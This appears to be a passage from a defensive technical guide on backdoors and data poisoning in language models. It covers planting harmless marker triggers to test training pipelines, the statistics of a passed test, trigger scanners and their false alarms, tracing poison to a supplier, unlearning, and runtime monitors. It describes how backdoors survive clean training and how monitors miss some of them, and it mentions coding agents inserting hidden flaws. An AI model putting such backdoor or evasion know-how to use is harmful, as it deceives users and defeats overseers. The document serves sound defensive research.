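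Attackers can also target the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used with those classifiers. A developer therefore has to test the classifier and the detector together.

An alarm may come several updates after the change that caused it, so one saved checkpoint is not enough. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (2020) addressed this problem for legitimate changes of task. Its system estimated when the new task began, returned to the nearest checkpoint before that point, and gave the new task its own set of weights. The same approach suits an update that may be poisoned. The operator can keep the old model in service, train a separate copy on the suspect data, and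 replace the old model only after independent evidence confirms that the change is legitimate.

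## Testing the whole pipeline and recovering from a failed test

Checking each stage separately does not show that the finished model is safe, because a backdoor can be invisible after one stage and strong after the next, and poison from two stages can combine. A developer can test the whole pipeline by planting harmless backdoors in the training data and measuring which reach the final model.

### Planting harmless markers

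A *marker* here means a trigger that the developer pairs with a harmless response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes suitable markers, which are fixed trigger sequences that make models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. Software can easily recognise this change of language, and the change does little harm if someone uses a marked model by mistake.

The test has five steps:

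1. Choose sources from the inventory and estimate how many records an attacker could get into each.
2. Add that many marked records to a copy of the raw data, before any filtering, so that the test also covers the screens.
3. Train on the copy with the real sequence of stages at a reduced scale.
4. After every stage, test the model on prompts with the marker, without it, and with strings that resemble it. Give a pretrained model a short round of clean SFT first, because some backdoors appear only then.
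5. Keep the marked data and models apart from production.

The result depends on the choice of marker, because clean training tends to remove behaviour that it contradicts. SFT data full of English questions with English answers contradicts a switch to French, so a developer who used only that marker could wrongly conclude that the pipeline removes poison in general. A second marker should concern something the later data never mentions, such as an invented product code that makes an agent print a certain word. Some marked records should state the association in ordinary prose, which was the more effective form in the agent experiments.

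### Which combinations of stages to run

With three stages, each either clean or marked, there are $2^3=8$ possible runs. If the developer can afford only four, these are the most useful for the pipeline in the example inventory, where one contractor supplies data for both SFT and preference training:

| Run | Pretraining | SFT | Preference training | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | Clean | Clean | How often the response occurs by chance |
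| 2 | Marked | Marked | Marked | The worst case |
| 3 | Marked | Clean | Clean | Whether poison from the web survives clean later stages |
| 4 | Clean | Marked | Marked | What a dishonest contractor could achieve |

The marked stages in runs 2 and 4 should share one marker, because the combined attacks described earlier depended on a shared trigger. The developer should start with runs 1 and 2. If the response is no more common in run 2 than in run 1, the other two runs are unlikely to show anything, and repeating run 2 with more marked records is a better use of the money. If run 4 fails, the developer has to run each of its marked stages alone to find out whether one would have been enough.

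A statistics textbook might suggest a different four runs, such as the three with one marked stage each and the one with all three marked. That choice suits experiments in which each factor acts separately, but it can mislead when stages interact. Suppose the behaviour appears only when both pretraining and SFT data are marked. Only the fully marked run then fails. It is one of the two runs with marked preference data, and neither of the other two runs fails, so preference training appears to be responsible although it has no effect.

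Before dropping any runs, the developer should work out how much compute that would save, because runs that begin the same way can share their early stages. All eight runs together need only two versions of the pretrained model, four of the SFT model and eight of the final model. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute, SFT 2 and preference training 1, sharing stages reduces the total for eight runs from 824 units to 216. The four runs in the table take 212. Dropping half the runs is therefore worthwhile mainly when the last stage takes a lot of compute.

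By putting a different marker in each stage, the developer can test all three single-stage cases in one run. The markers might interfere with each other, for instance by teaching the model to switch language after any odd string, so the developer should repeat the test with one marker alone if a result is surprising.

### When a small model misleads

A scaled-down test can understate the danger. Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined SFT and PPO attack that worked on larger models, and the agent backdoor grew stronger with model size. A scaled-down test can also overstate the danger, because shorter clean stages give the model less time to forget a marker.

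The developer also has to decide whether a smaller test corpus should keep the same number of marked records or the same share. In a corpus 100 times smaller than the real one, 250 marked documents make up a share 100 times larger. The main test should still keep the number, because the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Keeping the share constant would leave two or three documents, too few to teach the model anything, so the developer would learn almost nothing about the full-size pipeline from a pass.

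Testing two or three model sizes shows whether the rate rises with size. If it does, a pass on the smallest model should not count, and the developer should repeat the worst case on the largest model it can afford.

### How much a pass proves

Suppose the finished model never gives the marked response in $n$ independent trials. If its true rate is $p$ per attempt, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

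$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 trials the limit is about 0.3% per attempt. An attacker who gets 32 independent attempts could then succeed at least once with a probability of up to

$$1-(1-0.003)^{32}\approx 9\%$$

To bring this figure below 1%, the developer needs about 9,500 trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. If the developer collects 1,000 responses by running each of 100 prompts ten times, the test may miss a backdoor that works on only a few kinds of prompt. Even if no response fails the test, up to 3% of all prompts could still trigger the backdoor every time.

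These limits apply to one trained model, and training the same pipeline again can give a different result. If three complete runs all pass, the 95% upper limit on the share of future runs that would fail is $1-0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%. Few developers can afford enough runs to reduce that limit much, so they should test both the rehearsal model and the model they intend to release.

### What markers cannot show about unknown triggers

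All these figures come from prompts that contain the marker, so they measure how well the pipeline removes one kind of planted behaviour, not whether the real data contains a backdoor. If a real trigger appears in one of every million ordinary prompts, a test with 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 0.1% chance of including it. A failure is more informative than a pass, because a pipeline that lets a crude marker through would probably let a malicious one through too.

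Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and the amount had no clear relation to model size. Testers therefore don't always need the exact trigger, which makes the search easier, but they still have to find some part of it.

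### Scanning a finished model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It gives the model the opening of a chat, up to the point where the user's words would begin, and has it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Models tend to memorise their poisoned records, so the continuations often contain the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur, adds each candidate to a few ordinary prompts, and computes the average of

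$$\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each term. The first term is low if the candidate has little influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt, which is typical of triggers. The second is low if the candidate makes the output very predictable, and the third if it makes the model's usual answer improbable. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

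It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

The team also retested two scanners from 2025. BAIT looks for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. If one token leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt, that continuation is probably a planted response. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that BAIT's developers also tried it on three closed OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned through the company's API, so it does not need the weights. ICLScan puts examples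 of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, because backdoored models do so more often.

The table shows detection rates for the fixed-sentence backdoors.

| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
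| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that both rival scanners did worse than their developers had claimed. However, BAIT's percentages don't quite fit the number of models. A result of 92.3% is 12 out of 13, which is impossible with only 12 models, so the comparison may not use the same set for each scanner.

The Microsoft scanner also has limits. The team tested it on backdoors they had planted through SFT, nearly all of which used the same two fixed triggers. A model may memorise a few hundred poisoned documents less firmly when they are part of a huge pretraining corpus, and the scanner would then find fewer of them. The scanner's last step also used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a user would have to design further measures for other behaviours, although the team says the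 scanner requires no knowledge of the attacker's aim.

Triggers based on meaning, such as a date or a topic, are harder to find. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to recover such triggers when they already knew the harmful action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a detector that scores groups of prompts. In all eight backdoored models, the group with the trigger scored well above the baseline. Prompts on a neighbouring topic also scored high, so a tester may not need to guess the topic exactly. The high scores appeared before the model had trained long enough for the backdoor to work. If that holds more widely, the detector could reveal a weak backdoor that a later stage might strengthen.

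### False alarms and calibration

A detector's false-alarm rate may hold only for models trained in the same way as those used to measure it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a detector that scores how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and flags any model that scores higher than every model in a clean set. It caught every backdoor in the study. But when the researchers trained six clean models with different settings, it flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms and kept all 50 backdoored models in that test above the threshold. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since even with no false alarms the 95% upper limit is 39%. For the Qwen models, the threshold came from a single clean model.

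Low rates per iteration can also add up over a long search. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Across six models, the method found a trigger in 2.16% of iterations, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. It raised two false alarms in 1,185 iterations on clean models. If iterations were independent, a tester would need about 137 for a 95% chance of finding a trigger at the 2.16% average rate, and the same number on a clean model would carry about a 21% chance of a false alarm. In one of the six models, neither method found a trigger, so a longer search may not help with some backdoors.

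The planted test makes scanners more useful because it provides clean and marked models from the developer's own pipeline. The developer can use them to measure how many markers a scanner finds and how often it flags a clean model. The clean models should be trained with several learning rates and data mixes. If a model passes a scanner that reliably finds the markers, that is some evidence against similar backdoors, but not against backdoors with a different kind of trigger.

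### Tracing the behaviour to a source

When a model fails a test or misbehaves in use, the operator should first take it out of service and preserve its weights, data and logs, then find the earliest contaminated stage. If the trigger is known, the operator can test the middle saved checkpoint, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. With ten monthly checkpoints, this finds the first bad month in about four tests. The search is reliable only if the behaviour stays visible once it has appeared. Clean training can suppress a backdoor that later data revives, so the operator should also test the checkpoints just before the apparent start. If those checkpoints come from pretraining, they need a short round of clean SFT before the test.

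The operator can then use the transformation log to search the data from that stage for the trigger, the response and anything derived from the same pages. If the poison has no fixed wording, a text search fails, but the operator can instead train copies of the model from the last clean checkpoint, leaving out a different source each time. If the behaviour disappears only when one particular source is missing, that source is the likely cause. If it never disappears, two sources may each supply enough poison to cause it, so the operator should also leave out pairs.

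Researchers have worked on automating this step. Shan and colleagues studied it for neural networks in *Poison Forensics*. *UTrace* (2024) cites that paper and covers tracing poison when several parties train a model on private data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, the estimates of each record's effect described earlier, to find poisoned records and then remove their effect. These methods rank suspect records, and the operator should confirm the result by retraining without those records.

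If the trigger is unknown, it may be possible to recover it from the model. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a form of reinforcement learning that trains a poisoned model to output its own trigger. A candidate trigger found this way is easy to check by trying it on the model.

### Retraining, clean training or unlearning

Retraining without the bad data, from a checkpoint saved before the first contaminated stage, is the most reliable repair, but only if the operator removes all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments with 1% of the training data manipulated. Removing 80% of the manipulated records before retraining did not remove the harm, even though only about 0.2% of the data was still poisoned. Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that any poison left in the data puts the trigger back into the new model. An operator who has traced the poison to a supplier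 should therefore leave out everything from that supplier, even records that look clean.

Further clean training takes less computation. It is most promising when the operator knows the trigger and can write examples that pair it with the correct behaviour, because such data directly contradicts the backdoor. It can still fail, as it did with Hubinger and colleagues' backdoor, so the operator should also test similar triggers and use the relearning test described earlier to look for traces of the backdoor.

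Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular records without retraining from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods, using an image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters that they had trained to judge film reviews. They gave each method favourable conditions, with a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the original training computation. None matched retraining across the different attacks.

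The results were better for some attacks than the title suggests. In one availability attack, 1,250 poisoned images lowered the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. The simplest method, continued training on the clean data, raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. Against targeted attacks, the same method usually failed but kept accuracy high, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have thought it had worked. Two other methods reduced the classifier to random guessing.

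Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned records move the weights farther than the same number of ordinary ones, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also move the weights in a direction that clean data hardly affects. If $\Delta$ is the shift caused by the poison and $g$ is the gradient on clean data, one step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights along $\Delta$ in proportion to

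$$-\eta\,g\cdot\Delta$$

When the two directions are at right angles, this is zero and the shift remains no matter how long training lasts. The team checked these explanations only on linear and logistic regression, so they are weak evidence about language models. They do fit the pretraining experiments, in which clean stages barely changed behaviour outside their subject matter.

The usual audit of unlearning would have missed many of these failures. It tests whether an outsider can tell from the model's loss that a record was in the training data, and most of the methods did well on it. The team then added faint random noise to some training records and found that the unlearned model still showed traces of that noise with every method. An operator can run a similar test with markers by trying to remove them with the unlearning method and then checking whether they still work.

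Newer results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers and found that how well it removed poison varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *BackFlush* (2026) reports much better results on language models, without knowledge of the trigger. The backdoors' attack success rate was 95–99% before treatment, apparently with one attempt per prompt. One version of the method reduced this to below 1% and preserved the quality of the model's text, while another reached 1–4% but made the text noticeably worse. The developers ran these tests themselves on backdoors they had planted, and the results do not show how the method handles poison from pretraining.

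Some unlearning methods also work with an incomplete list of the poisoned records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that one method removed a simple image backdoor when it knew only 10% of the manipulated records, where retraining would fail. In image tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the same method did not match retraining against subtler poison. Schoepf and Foster's improved version cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Unlearning may therefore be a reasonable stopgap when nobody can identify all the poison or afford to retrain.

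Removing the part of the network that recognises the trigger may not stop the triggered response. *LLM Forensics* found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Suppressing certain other features did stop the triggered response.

Any repaired model has to pass the test that the old one failed, with enough new prompts to give a useful upper limit. The operator should also rerun the planted test if the repair changed the pipeline.

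### Why old checkpoints are worth keeping

Suppose a developer updates a model at the end of every month. Poisoned data from one supplier enters the March update, and someone discovers the backdoor in November. All eight models from March to October may contain it. If the developer kept the February checkpoint and every month's data, it can repeat the eight updates without that supplier's data. If it kept only the three latest checkpoints, all of them come after the poisoned update, so it has to go back to the original release, or pretrain again if it didn't keep that either.

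At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes. Saving the optimizer's state as well might add 56 gigabytes, so ten complete checkpoints would need about 700 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The disk costs very little compared with pretraining. Deleting checkpoints after three months makes sense only if the developer expects to discover every attack by then.

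Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining are less useful because developers usually shuffle the data. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the corpus, the first appears on average after 0.4% of training, and nearly every later checkpoint has been trained on some poison. The developer then has to pretrain again or rely on clean training and unlearning. Checkpoints saved between stages are still useful, since poison in the SFT data cannot have affected the pretrained model.

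### Limiting what the deployed model can do

No test described here can rule out an unknown backdoor, so the operator should also limit the damage one could do. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the more practical defence for agents, because nobody can guarantee clean pretraining data. Besides restricting commands and having a person confirm risky ones, the operator can run the agent in a sandbox isolated from other systems, give it only the permissions its task requires, and have a classifier check each action before it runs.

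Monitoring the model while it runs can add protection. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, watch for stretches of text in which the model is unusually certain of every token, since it may then be reciting a planted response. They report detecting nearly 100% of triggered responses with a negligible false-alarm rate in most cases. This method might miss a backdoor that produces varied text. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a monitor that does not rely on unusual activations. On Llama 3.1 8B it separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC of 0.987–0.992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In another test with a more complex trigger, it was also almost perfect, while two monitors based on activations did little better than chance.

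Limiting a model's actions offers little protection against a chatbot that states a planted falsehood, or a coding agent that adds a subtle flaw to a program it has permission to edit. In those cases, someone still has to check the model's output, for example by having a second person review code before anyone runs it.
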